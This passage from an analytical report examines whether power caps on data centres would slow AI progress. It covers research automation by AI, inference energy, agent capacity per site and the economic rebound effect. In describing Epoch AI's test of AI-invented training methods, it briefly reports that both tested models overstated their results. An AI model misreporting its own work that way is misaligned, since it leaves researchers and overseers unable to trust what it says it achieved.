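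The evidence for the model is thin. Time horizons and compute both grew steadily over the same years, but so did spending, staff and training data, so the historical trend alone can't show that compute made time horizons longer. Whitfill and colleagues found that the time horizon rises with training compute at a similar rate in two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, although the gains seem to level off in the largest models. The model assumes that more experiment compute leads to better algorithms. The basic model leaves out research labor, so it cannot represent a world in which AI systems do the research.

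The AI Futures Model, from the group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, includes labor as well as compute. One of its developers used it to forecast when an AI system could do all the coding at a leading AI company if training and experiment compute stopped growing at the start of 2027. The freeze moved the forecast from 2030 to 2039, which lengthened the wait from the start of the freeze from about three years to twelve. A freeze starting in 2029 would lengthen the wait only from 1.2 years to 2.2, because developers would keep all the compute they had by then.

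In the developer's simplified reasoning, ten times as much experiment compute makes research about 2.5 times as productive, so experiment compute provides about 70 percent of the growth in research effort and researchers provide the rest. If compute stopped growing, algorithmic progress would average about half its normal rate over the first twelve years and gradually slow to about 30 percent. The freeze would also stop training compute from growing, which would slow capability growth further.

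A power limit would have a smaller effect than this, because better chips would still add compute. By the same arithmetic, if experiment compute grew by a factor of 1.4 a year, research effort would grow at roughly half its normal rate. The next table combines these results with algorithmic gains of a factor of 3 to 10 a year. It assumes a worldwide freeze on AI power that has lasted long enough for developers to have stopped lengthening their training runs.

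| Assumption about algorithms | Algorithmic gain per year | Growth of effective compute per year |
|---|---|---|
| Progress continues at the same pace | 3 to 10 | 4 to 14 |
| Doublings take twice as long | 1.7 to 3.2 | 2.4 to 4.4 |
| Progress slows in proportion to compute | 1.4 to 1.9 | 1.9 to 2.7 |

The middle row seems the most likely if people continue to do most of the research. Effective compute would still grow, but a tenfold increase would take 1.5 to 2.5 years, compared with about a year or less without the freeze.

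### AI systems as researchers

The forecasts above would be too pessimistic about progress if AI systems could replace much of the compute that a limit withholds. AI systems might do this by adding research labor, since a company can run many copies of a model, or by choosing better experiments, which would get more progress from the same chips. Some forecasters expect a software intelligence explosion, which a power limit would do little to prevent. In this scenario, AI systems improve AI methods, the improved systems do still better research, and capabilities rise quickly with no new hardware.

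Extra labor alone probably can't replace growth in compute. In the AI Futures Model, unlimited coding labor multiplies research effort by at most 15 if compute does not grow. Better choice of experiments could matter more, and *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill directly. It gave each model eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as selecting training data or fine-tuning a model. The model designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent wrote and ran the code for every model. Each attempt had up to 40 hours of computing on a single H100. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and the best human attempt on each problem was the baseline.

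Jaffe and Sherburn scored models by how much less compute the models needed to match a result. If an expert reaches a score in 40 hours and a model reaches it in 20, the model has a multiplier of 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3 (95 percent interval 1.15 to 4.37). An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. The best models' multiplier had doubled every three months since December 2025.

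At that pace the multiplier would grow 16-fold in a year. Frontier developers' compute for experiments grows about threefold a year, so if the result carried over to their research, choosing better experiments would more than make up for a freeze in that compute. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Model as a test, the model's estimate of the chance that improving research judgment alone would set off an accelerating loop rose from 51 to 88 percent.

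There are strong reasons to doubt that the result carries over. The problems used one chip and had fast, clean scoring. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, the multipliers of two models fell by about half. The quality of the models' final results, regardless of the compute used, improved much more slowly than the multiplier, doubling every 14.6 months. None of the 540 submissions or about 1,600 further experiments from the best attempts contained a component that was new to the literature, and the best submissions mostly combined known methods. The human experts didn't invent anything either. An experiment on one H100 also cannot reveal a method that helps only in large runs.

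TasteVal also gave every researcher a fixed problem, so it did not test how well they choose what to work on. Anthropic built a benchmark called TASTE for a related skill, judging which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. It has 92 pairs of proposals, and Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree with the labels 77 percent of the time. When the benchmark was released in August, the best model agreed with the labels 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

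Companies' own records show that AI systems do a growing share of AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks of up to a few days under human direction. By mid-August its agents did 3.1 workdays of work for every workday of its human researchers. But people had to step in at least once in over half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. By October agents finished without help 46 percent of the two- to four-hour research tasks they received, up from 23 percent in March. They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of the time at writing code for running models, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

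OpenAI also says compute limits its research, and expects this limit to matter more as agents remove other bottlenecks. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but the company's compute had also grown a lot, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from agents.

In October, Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on its new model. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The company attributed the model's better-than-expected score partly to more compute. A few weeks later, it credited Gemini's advances to recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build its successors, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026). The October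 finding is more useful here because it rests on a measured trend.

In October, Epoch AI ran the most direct test of whether AI models can invent training methods, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*. It gave two models thousands of dollars' worth of experiments to develop a method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both models overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method.

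These results are consistent with each other if AI is already good at tuning and combining known methods but still poor at finding new ones. Tuning could keep algorithms improving for some time under a power limit, though with diminishing returns. Lasting progress would need new methods, and the limit would restrict the compute needed to test them at scale. Ho thinks this bottleneck makes a software intelligence explosion less likely but still possible, and gives about a 15 percent chance to a 100,000-fold gain in software efficiency within a year of automating AI research. Models are improving so quickly that the evidence on how well AI finds new methods could be out of date within months.

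AI models that do research also use power. In TasteVal, an average attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282. The H100 accounted for at most $100 of that, and most of the rest paid for running the AI models. Jaffe and Sherburn also tested a version of an older model, Opus 5.0, that had to keep thinking while it waited for results. It used experiments 1.38 times as efficiently, though the interval of 0.86 to 2.18 includes no gain, and each attempt cost 53 percent more. Under a power limit, a company would have to take the electricity for that extra thinking from its experiments or its customers. The tradeoff improves as experiments get larger, because a test on a thousand chips uses far more power than the model that plans it.

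## How running a model differs from training it

The growth rates so far are for effective compute, but developers can improve a model's results after training by spending more computation on each answer. Limiting effective compute therefore does not limit capability in the way the fourth premise requires. Running a model also takes far fewer chips than training it, so a power limit that stops a company from training a model may not stop anyone from using it.

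### How many chips a trained model needs

Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 AI chips, but a cluster of only a few can run it, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026). Training means processing trillions of words within a few months, so developers divide the work among many chips. Answering one question takes a tiny fraction of the operations that training does, and the chips that run a model mainly need enough memory to hold its parameters.

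Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that anyone can download, has a trillion parameters. At 4 bits each, they take up 500 gigabytes, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). One of Nvidia's Blackwell chips has about 186 gigabytes of memory, so three can hold the model. At Colossus 2's power per chip, those three would draw about 6.5 kilowatts, roughly a three-thousandth of the 20 MW threshold in the federal bill. Operators usually run a model this large on a rack of 72 linked chips, which can serve many users at once. A 20 MW site has enough power for nearly 130 of those racks. Smaller models can run on fewer chips. In *Where Do the Joules Go?*, Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran an OpenAI model with 120 billion parameters on a single Blackwell chip.

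A power threshold therefore can't limit what people do with a model that already exists. It can only keep developers from training the model, and a developer the threshold doesn't cover may train it anyway. The parameters of the best open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Barnett argues that once a developer has trained a dangerous model, other governments might never be able to verify that it had deleted every copy. To contain such a model, governments would have to monitor even small clusters that draw about as much power as a few domestic ovens, which is much harder than restricting training.

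### More computation for each question

Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A reasoning model writes thousands of tokens of intermediate steps before answering. An operator can also run a model many times on the same question and choose among the answers.

When OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it reported how much extra inference helped on AIME, a qualifying exam for the American mathematical olympiad. An earlier model, GPT-4o, solved 12 percent of the problems. With one attempt at each problem, o1 solved 74 percent. Its score rose to 83 percent when OpenAI took the most common answer from 64 attempts, and to 93 percent when a scoring program picked the best of 1,000 attempts. Part of the jump from 12 to 74 percent came from o1's training. The rise from 74 to 93 percent took no further training of o1, only a separate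 scoring program and a thousand times as much inference.

Long reasoning also takes a lot of energy. Chung and colleagues compared models answering graduate-level science questions with reasoning turned on and models holding ordinary conversations with it turned off. The science answers averaged 6,988 tokens and 4,625 joules, and the conversational ones 717 tokens and 184 joules. The science answers were about ten times as long but took 25 times the energy, because long answers fill a chip's memory and leave room for fewer users at once. Qwen 3 32B, which can run with reasoning on or off, used 23 times as much energy on the science questions as on the conversations. The two tasks differ, so the comparison doesn't measure how much energy reasoning adds to a single question.

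Extra inference probably explains some of the recent speed-up in AI progress. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capability index had risen almost twice as fast over the previous two years as over the two years before that. The change came around April 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived. Developers also greatly expanded reinforcement learning in the same period, so we can't tell from the trend how much of the speed-up came from longer answers and how much from better training.

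For a developer whose training compute has stopped growing, extra inference shortens the delay before a model can solve a given hard problem and raises any ceiling on what the developer's best model can do. But training uses power once and improves every later answer, whereas extra inference uses more power on each question. An operator with fixed power who made a thousand attempts at every question could answer only a thousandth as many questions. The fourth premise therefore fails for a small number of important problems but nearly holds for everyday use by millions of people.

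### How many copies a site can run

The number of copies of a model that can run within a power limit depends on how many fit on each chip. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a benchmark that measures this for coding agents, models that work through a programming task in many steps, such as reading files and running tests. The benchmark replays recorded sessions of up to 200 turns, with requests that average about 27,000 tokens of instructions and history. It adds agents until the system can no longer respond quickly enough.

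Nvidia reports that its GB300 system ran 57.5 agents per chip with the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro at the slowest of three service levels. A 20 MW site can power about 9,200 Blackwell chips, so it could run roughly 530,000 agents at once.

Epoch AI's analysis of the compute crunch provides a rough check. Epoch estimates that the 3.4 million Blackwell chips in Nvidia's largest systems could together produce 6 billion tokens a second running Kimi K2.6 if each request included 25,000 tokens of history. That is about 1,760 tokens a second per chip, enough for 50 agents each writing 35 tokens a second. The two figures agree well, given that they come from different models and methods.

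Half a million agents aren't equivalent to half a million engineers, because agents often fail and spend part of their time waiting for tools. Even so, the figure shows that a 20 MW threshold does little to limit the number of copies. Each rack that runs a model works almost independently, whereas sites that train one model together have to keep exchanging updates. A company could therefore spread its agents over any number of small sites with ordinary connections. Only a cap on its total power would limit how many it could run.

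The chips that train a model can run it afterwards. A company that had just trained a model on 100,000 Blackwell chips could use them to run about 5 million agents if the model were like Kimi K2.6, or fewer if it were larger.

### How operators cut the energy per answer

At a site with fixed power, the number of answers per second is the power divided by the energy each answer takes, so halving that energy doubles the rate. Operators have found several ways to reduce the energy per answer.

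Batching, or processing many users' requests together, matters most. To produce a token, the chips have to read the model's parameters from memory, and they can use one reading for hundreds of users. By Epoch AI's calculation, a 72-chip rack running Kimi K2.6 at its theoretical speed would take 0.87 seconds to write 1,000 tokens for one user, and only 1.3 seconds to write 1,000 tokens for each of 870 users. Chung and colleagues measured a three- to fivefold reduction in energy per token from larger batches. Each user waits longer for a reply, so an operator who promises fast answers has to give up some of the saving.

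Lower-precision numbers save less energy than their gains in speed and memory suggest. Using 8-bit numbers doubles a chip's top speed and halves the memory a model needs, but in batches of 65 to 256 requests, the 8-bit versions that Chung and colleagues tested used a median of only 11 percent less energy per token. In batches of 8 to 16, they used 30 percent more, because converting between formats adds work and small batches leave much of the chip idle.

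Mixture-of-experts models can also save energy. One version of Qwen 3 activates only 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token, and it used 3.56 times less energy per token than a 32-billion-parameter version that activates all of them. The idle parameters still take up memory, though. A version with 235 billion parameters, of which 22 billion are active, needed more energy than the 32-billion version because it had to run on more chips.

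In speculative decoding, a small model guesses the next several tokens and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass. When the guesses are right, the chips read the large model's parameters once for several tokens instead of once for each. According to Epoch AI, this triples the speed of writing the response but doesn't speed up reading the user's request, so the overall gain is 1.6 to 2 times.

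New chips also reduce the energy per answer, but measurements of how much differ widely. Chung and colleagues found that the Blackwell B200 used less energy than the older H100 in 63 of 72 comparisons of language models at the same response speed. The median saving was 35 percent, or about 1.5 times as many tokens per joule. For coding agents, Nvidia reports 61,400 agents per megawatt of chip power on the GB300 and 2,600 on the H200, an improved H100. Besides the chips themselves, this 24-fold gap has two likely causes. The GB300 system links 72 chips, so it can run a large mixture-of-experts model in much bigger batches than an eight-chip server can. Nvidia also tuned the GB300 setup, while Artificial Analysis configured the H200 and warned that it might have more room for improvement.

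The next generation of hardware may widen the gap again. NVIDIA's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* reports that the Vera Rubin system delivers up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt of the GB300. This is a peak figure for one model and one kind of work, so it overstates what a typical site would gain.

Researchers are also changing the network design. *Rethinking the Energy Bill of Large Language Model Inference*, from Fraunhofer IIS, reports that a request with a 16,000-token prompt and a 1,000-token answer took 495 joules on a standard Transformer and 267 joules on Mamba2, a newer design that needs less computation for long texts.

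### Energy per Gemini prompt

The savings from these methods overlap, so multiplying them together would overstate the total. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports the combined savings for Google's Gemini assistant, counting electricity for ordinary processors, idle machines and cooling. The median text prompt used 0.24 watt-hours in May 2025, 33 times less than a year before. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues attribute a factor of 23 to better models and 1.4 to keeping machines busier. At that rate, a site with 20 MW of facility power could answer two billion median prompts a day.

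The 33-fold fall reflects Google's mix of models rather than a saving on one model. Elsworth and colleagues found the median by ranking the models by average energy per prompt and taking the figure for the model that served the middle prompt. If Google moved everyday questions from a large model to a small one, the median would drop sharply even if neither model had become more efficient. Mytton points out in *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts* that Elsworth and colleagues don't explain which models they compared. Google lists smaller models made by distillation among its sources of savings, and they probably account for much of the fall.

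A fairer test of software holds the model and chips fixed. *Energy Improvements Over Time* (ML.ENERGY Newsletter, 2026) reports that a year of software optimizations lowered the energy that the same model used on the same hardware. *InferenceMAX* (Chen, Patel and Nishball, 2025) describes software as improving continuously between the yearly releases of new chips. But the room for such gains is limited. Fernandez (2025) found that combining the available optimizations cut energy by up to 73 percent compared with using none, a factor of 3.7. An operator who uses large batches and speculative decoding already has most of that reduction.

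Energy use per prompt also varies widely around the median. *Benchmarking Energy, Water, and Carbon Footprint of LLM Inference* (Jegham, 2025) estimated that the most energy-intensive models used more than 29 watt-hours for a long prompt, over 65 times as much as the most efficient ones. A site that could answer two billion median Gemini prompts a day could answer only about 17 million long prompts with the most energy-intensive models.

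### Agent capacity and power

The number of agents the world's chips can run is growing much faster than the power the chips draw. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the number of agents rose 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while computing capacity in 8-bit operations rose 2.6-fold. The agent estimate uses an index, described in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, that counts a chip's memory and its connections to other chips as well as its operations per second. Memory and connections matter for agents because a chip often spends more time fetching data than doing arithmetic. Chipmakers have been improving both quickly.

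Power grew less than either compute or agent capacity. At the usual 1.4-fold yearly gain in operations per watt, 2.6 times the compute needs about 1.9 times the power, a little less than the growth in power Epoch AI found for the largest data center and for frontier training. If agent capacity grew 4.6-fold on 1.9 times the power, each watt supported about 2.5 times as many agents as the year before. Counted in doublings, about 60 percent of the growth in agent capacity came from supporting more agents per watt and 40 percent from adding watts. A worldwide freeze on AI power would have removed only the 40 percent, as long as operators could still replace their chips.

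### A fixed 20 MW site after two years

These rates give an idea of how many more tokens a site could serve without drawing more power. With today's Blackwell chips and 25,000 tokens of history per request, a 20 MW site produces about 16 million tokens a second. The table shows how many it could produce after two years if the operator keeps replacing old chips.

| Basis for the estimate | What stays the same | Gain per year | Gain after two years |
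|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per watt of new chips | The model | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| Agent capacity per watt | The model | 2.5 times | 6 times |
| Price of a given level of performance, slowest fall | The quality of the answer | 9 times | 81 times |
| Energy per median Gemini prompt | Only the product | 33 times | About 1,100 times |

With the same model, the site would produce between 32 million and 100 million tokens a second. The lower figure matches Epoch AI's forecast in May that the world's capacity to run a fixed model would grow no faster than its computing power. The higher figure assumes that a very good year repeats, but Epoch expects growth to slow. If the law banned replacing chips, as the federal bill might, the operator would get only the software gains.

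The other two rows allow the model to change. Epoch AI found that the price of inference at a fixed level of performance had fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Operators can charge less for the same capabilities because newer, smaller models can match older ones. Prices also reflect competition and the cost of chips, so the energy per answer may have fallen by less. Google's 33-fold gain is even less likely to repeat, since a company can move its everyday questions to a small model only once. A cautious estimate is that after two years the site could give tens of times as many answers of today's quality.

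A power cap meant to limit the number of copies therefore weakens quickly. If a government capped a site at 20 MW to keep it below half a million agents, the same site could run one to three million with the same model two years later, and many more if a smaller model had become as good.

### Where a power cap still limits the work

Power still limits how much work gets done in the most demanding uses of AI, because they take so much inference. One reason is that some tasks are long. An agent that has worked for hours has a long history of files, test results and earlier steps, and the model has to draw on it for every new token. Epoch AI calculates that the world's Blackwell chips could produce 20 billion tokens a second with 8,000 tokens of history, but only 500 million with 128,000. With the longer history, a 20 MW site could run about 39,000 agents instead of hundreds of thousands. Operators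 can reduce this effect by storing the processed history between requests, as the AgentPerf benchmark allows.

If each of those agents made a thousand attempts at every step, as o1 did on the mathematics exam, the site could run only about 39 of them. An operator with fixed power has to choose between many ordinary tasks and a few very thorough ones, and a company with more power can do more of both. A research project that keeps 1,000 MW of computers busy for a week would take a 20 MW site with the same chips almost a year, even if the agents could divide the work perfectly. If agent capacity per watt kept growing 2.5 times a year, a 20 MW site refitted two years later could do the job in about eight weeks.

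A power cap delays work like this. It keeps an operator from getting the results that need the most compute, though a few years later the same results need less compute and become possible under the cap. The cap also makes large sites easier to supervise than small ones. Barnett notes that if dangerous capabilities took a lot of inference, they might be feasible only on large clusters that governments already monitored. That protection would last only until the same work needed little enough compute to run on a small cluster.

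Some Apple engineers may spend up to $300 a day on AI, according to reports cited by Epoch AI. That would buy about 25 million tokens a day from Kimi K2.6. At that rate, a 20 MW site could supply roughly 56,000 of the world's 30 million or so software engineers if each request includes 25,000 tokens of history, or fewer than 5,000 if each includes 128,000. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents has recently been doubling about every month.

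In May, Epoch AI estimated that worldwide demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, partly because cheaper models make new uses worthwhile, while capacity was growing 3.4-fold. Demand growing that fast would outpace a 2.5-fold yearly gain from better chips, so a site with fixed power would run more agents every year but meet a shrinking share of demand.

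## What the rebound effect predicts under a cap

Demand for AI grows partly because each answer keeps getting cheaper. Economists have studied this kind of response since 1865, when William Stanley Jevons argued in *The Coal Question* that more efficient steam engines increased Britain's coal use, at a time when many people feared the country would run out of coal and some hoped better engines would make it last longer. James Watt's engine needed less coal for each job than earlier engines did, so factory owners found it worth using for many more jobs, and the country burned more coal.

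The rebound effect is the part of an expected energy saving that is lost because efficiency makes a service cheaper and people use more of it. Research on it mostly covers people and companies that can buy as much energy as they like. AI companies under a power cap cannot, so the findings may not apply directly to them.

### Direct, indirect and economy-wide rebound

Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner (2015), in *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy*, give the example of an air conditioner that uses 100 kilowatt-hours a year. A more efficient model should save 10. If the owner runs it longer and uses an extra 1 kilowatt-hour, the actual saving is 9 and the rebound is 10 percent:

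rebound = 1 − (actual saving ÷ expected saving)

Direct rebound comes from using the improved product more, as when the owner of an efficient car drives farther. Indirect rebound comes from spending the money saved on something else that takes energy, such as a flight. Economy-wide rebound includes both and adds the effects on prices and growth. If a whole country switches to efficient cars, for example, demand for oil falls, the price drops, and other buyers use more. When rebound exceeds 100 percent, energy use rises above its old level. Economists call this backfire, and it is what Jevons described.

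AI can cause rebound in all these ways. Programmers run more coding agents when agents get cheaper, which is direct rebound. A company that spends less on serving its customers can use the savings to train a larger model, which is indirect rebound. Cheap AI may also speed up economic growth, which raises energy use in other industries.

### The link to price elasticity

The size of direct rebound depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which demand rises when the price falls by 1 percent. (Economists usually write it with a minus sign, which the figures here leave out.) Suppose that electricity is the only cost of computation and that new chips do 1.4 times as much work per watt, the usual yearly gain. The cost of each operation falls by 29 percent. If e is the elasticity, then

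computation grows by a factor of 1.4^e

energy use changes by a factor of 1.4^(e − 1)

With no rebound, energy use would fall by 29 percent. The table shows what happens instead.

| Elasticity | Computation | Energy use | Rebound | Rebound if electricity is a tenth of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +18% | −15% | 46% | 4% |
| 1 | +40% | No change | 100% | 7% |
| 1.5 | +66% | +18% | 164% | 11% |

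An elasticity of 1 is the dividing line. Below it, efficiency saves some energy, and above it, efficiency backfires.

The last column is closer to the real cost of AI. Spread over five years, Colossus 2's capital cost of $38 million per megawatt comes to $7.6 million a year. With cooling and other overhead, a megawatt of computers uses about 11,400 megawatt-hours a year, which would cost about $800,000 at $70 per megawatt-hour. Electricity is roughly a tenth of the total. A chip that saves 29 percent of the electricity but costs as much per operation as the old one cuts the total cost by only 3 percent, so users have little reason to use more computing.

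Many efficiency gains in AI, though, lower the cost of chips as well as electricity. Software that lets a chip answer twice as many questions halves both costs per answer, and better training methods similarly reduce both. For these gains, the larger rebounds in the middle of the table are the better guide.

### Evidence from households and whole economies

Gillingham and colleagues reviewed estimates for driving and household electricity. They favored experiments and studies that followed the same places or people over time, because in a simple comparison between regions, other differences can look like the effect of price. Most short-run and medium-run elasticities were between 0.05 and 0.4, which suggests that increased use cancels 5 to 40 percent of the expected saving. In one field trial, researchers gave households more efficient clothes washers and found an elasticity of only 0.06.

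Programs that replace appliances can cause a larger rebound because the new product may be better in ways besides efficiency. After a Mexican program helped households replace old appliances, electricity use fell by only 7 percent in those that got a new refrigerator and rose in those that got a new air conditioner. Part of the rebound may have come from the new machines being larger or quieter, and not just from their lower running costs.

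Gillingham and colleagues guessed that total rebound, including effects on energy prices and growth, would rarely exceed 60 percent. They attributed about 30 points of this to consumers, 25 to energy prices and 5 to growth. They found no convincing evidence of backfire, but also very little evidence on new inventions that efficiency makes possible, the source of rebound that matters most for AI.

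*Energy efficiency and economy-wide rebound effects* (Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies of whole economies and found higher figures. In 21 of them, researchers simulated an economy with and without an efficiency gain, and the average rebound was 58 percent. The other 12 used various methods, including statistical analysis of historical data, and averaged 71 percent. One of these analyzed American data from 1973 to 2016 and found that rebound reached about 100 percent within four years.

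The estimates behind these averages vary enormously. Simulated rebounds ranged from about 12 percent to over 200 percent depending on the assumptions, and one historical study estimated an implausible rebound of minus 2,716 percent for Brazil. The evidence that the economy-wide rebound is large is stronger than the evidence for any particular estimate of its size.

Simulations described in the review put the rebound from more efficient industry at over 100 percent for Scotland but about 30 percent for the United Kingdom as a whole. Scotland sells much of its electricity to England and Wales, so when production in Scotland became cheaper, it could export a lot more, while the United Kingdom exported little. AI companies also sell to customers far from their data centers, and a place where computing becomes cheaper can take business from elsewhere, so its rebound may be closer to Scotland's.

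### Data centers since 2010

The best-known case against backfire in computing is a 2020 paper in *Science* by Eric Masanet and colleagues, which estimated the electricity use of the world's data centers. Between 2010 and 2018, computing rose 6.5-fold while energy use rose only 6 percent, to 205 terawatt-hours, so each unit of electricity supported about six times as much computing in 2018 as in 2010.

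Data center energy use stayed almost flat in the 2010s. If computing had also stayed flat, energy use would have fallen by 84 percent. Growth in computing more than offset that saving, so the formula gives a rebound of 107 percent. That figure overstates the effect of efficiency, because people would have watched more video and used more online services even without better servers. Nobody knows how much of the growth the efficiency gains caused, because we can't observe the 2010s without them.

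Mytton explains in *AI data center energy in 2026* that the gains were so large because companies moved their work from inefficient server rooms to large cloud data centers, where operators kept machines busier and used less power for cooling. Companies can make that move only once. AI developers already start in the most efficient buildings, so future savings have to come from better chips, models and software.

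Data centers' energy use has since risen faster. *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data* (2026) reports that the work done by data centers grew 340 percent from 2015 to 2022, while their energy use grew 20 to 70 percent. Work per unit of energy improved by about 15 to 20 percent a year, compared with 25 percent in the period Masanet studied. According to *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (2026), data centers' electricity use grew 12 percent a year in the five years to 2024, a total rise of about three-quarters.

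In *Plateau That Never Comes*, Gujral, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) examined the sustainability reports of Google, Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft, Meta and the data center operator Equinix. All five companies described efficiency gains alongside plans for continued growth, and none promised to limit its total computing. The reports can't show that efficiency caused the growth, but they show how these companies intend to use the savings. Gujral and colleagues want governments to set enforceable limits on total resource use, because efficiency alone does not guarantee that it will fall.

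### How demand for AI responds to price

Economists have begun to measure the elasticity of demand for tokens. Much of the data comes from OpenRouter, a service that developers use to send requests to many companies' models. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) combined OpenRouter data with data from Microsoft's cloud service. Their preliminary short-run elasticities are just above 1, which they interpret as limited scope for backfire. Lisk (2026) estimated elasticities of 0.78 to 1.10 for groups of models on OpenRouter, depending on the assumed number of potential customers.

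An elasticity near 1 implies that increased usage offsets nearly all of the savings that companies pass on through lower prices. The estimates could overstate how much total demand responds to price, because some customers respond to a price cut by switching from another model, which adds no tokens overall. They could also understate it, because developers don't have time in the short run to build new products around cheaper models.

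How much demand responds to price also varies between users. *State of AI* (2026), which analyzes 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, describes overall demand as inelastic (it responds little to price). Businesses keep paying for the best models when the work is valuable. But people found so many more tasks for some very cheap and fast models that they used more tokens in total.

Spending data suggest that demand responds more strongly to price. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the price of a token had fallen more than 90 percent since 2023, while spending on language models had doubled since late 2025. If nothing else had changed, rising spending at falling prices would mean an elasticity above 1. But models also became much more useful, so customers would have bought more tokens even at the old price.

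*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) shows how hard it is to separate these causes. Coding agents used 41,000 tokens per request in March 2026 and 118,000 in October, while the price for a given quality fell. But the paper's regressions could not establish whether lower prices raised or lowered the number of tokens per request. Users give harder jobs to better models, so a model's price, quality and task length all change together.

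The evidence on computing outside AI is just as unsettled. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026) reviews conflicting studies of demand for rented cloud computers and notes that none of them measures demand for the matrix arithmetic that AI chips do.

Training is a clearer case of developers using efficiency gains to scale up. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Implications of Artificial Intelligence–Related Data Center Electricity Use and Emissions* (2025), William Dally of Nvidia said that AI hardware had become 1,250 times as efficient between 2012 and 2024. He also said that the computing needed to train models had grown by a factor of ten million. If the two figures cover the same years, the electricity needed for the largest runs rose about 8,000-fold despite the better chips. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) similarly concludes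 that improvements in hardware and algorithms appear to have fueled larger runs. Developers might have built larger models anyway, but they could not have afforded runs of the present size on 2012 chips.

According to *Expert Assessment* (2025), Meta found that its electricity use for AI kept rising despite large efficiency gains, because the gains encouraged its staff to develop new uses.

Demand for most products eventually levels off. A household needs only so many clean clothes, for example. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) argues that demand for reasoning models may not, because a model can always use extra computation to reason for longer or search more widely for answers. This doesn't establish that users would pay for the extra computation, and small models already answer many questions correctly.

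### When companies cannot use more power

A power cap is binding if companies would use more power without it. Under a binding cap, a 1.4-fold efficiency gain produces 1.4 times as much computation from the same power, whatever the elasticity. Measured in energy, rebound is exactly 100 percent, because companies use all the energy they save. The cap helps limit emissions because it rules out backfire, but it does not stop the computation available for AI from growing as fast as efficiency does.

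The table of elasticities shows how much computation a government would prevent by capping power at the level companies already use. At an elasticity of 1.5, a year's gain in efficiency would raise computation by 66 percent without the cap and 40 percent with it. At an elasticity of 1, computation would grow by 40 percent either way, so the cap would not reduce the extra use that cheaper computation causes. At 0.5, energy use would fall below the cap, so the cap would no longer limit computation.

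That calculation leaves out everything else that raises demand, such as better models, more customers and a richer economy. *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* suggests that these matter more than price. In its simulations of the United States to 2050, changing the price elasticity from 0.2 to 1.2 moved AI electricity use by no more than 5 percent. Changing how strongly demand grows with national income moved it from 56 percent below the baseline to 146 percent above. The modelers assumed both responses, so the results show which one matters more but not which values are right.

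Recent growth suggests that a cap at today's level would bind for some time. The power used by the world's AI chips has grown by a factor of about 1.8 each year, even though the chips have kept improving. The cap would stop binding only if efficiency grew faster than demand, which has not happened in recent years.

Under a binding cap, electricity's small share of the cost of AI no longer limits rebound. Without a cap, a chip that does 1.4 times as much work per watt saves an operator about $230,000 a year in electricity per megawatt, which is little reason to replace working equipment. Under a cap, the same chip lets the operator do 40 percent more computation on a site that cannot otherwise grow. At $8.4 million a year for each megawatt of computing, the extra work would be worth about $3.4 million a year per megawatt, roughly 15 times the saving on electricity. Operators would still have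 to pay for the new chips, but they would replace old ones sooner than they do now.

Elasticity still affects prices under a cap. If the supply of computation grows by a factor of 1.4 while demand is otherwise unchanged, the price has to fall until customers use it all, and elasticity determines how far it falls.

| Elasticity | Computation under the cap | Price | Companies' total revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
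| 0.5 | +40% | −49% | −29% |
| 1 | +40% | −29% | No change |
| 1.5 | +40% | −20% | +12% |

With an elasticity of 0.5, the companies as a group would earn more by keeping their old chips. A single company would still gain from better chips, because it could take customers from the others. So efficiency would keep rising as long as companies competed, but a cap that left only two or three large suppliers might weaken the incentive to improve it.

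Power saved on serving customers can also go to training. Suppose a site capped at 20 MW uses 15 MW to answer questions and 5 MW to train models, and new software halves the energy per answer. If customers ask no more questions than before, answering them takes 7.5 MW, and the company can raise its training power to 12.5 MW, 2.5 times as much. If customers ask twice as many questions, the company has no extra power for training. Weak growth in demand for answers could thus speed up the development of new models, if the company thinks training is the best use of the power.

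### Where the efficiency of American cars went

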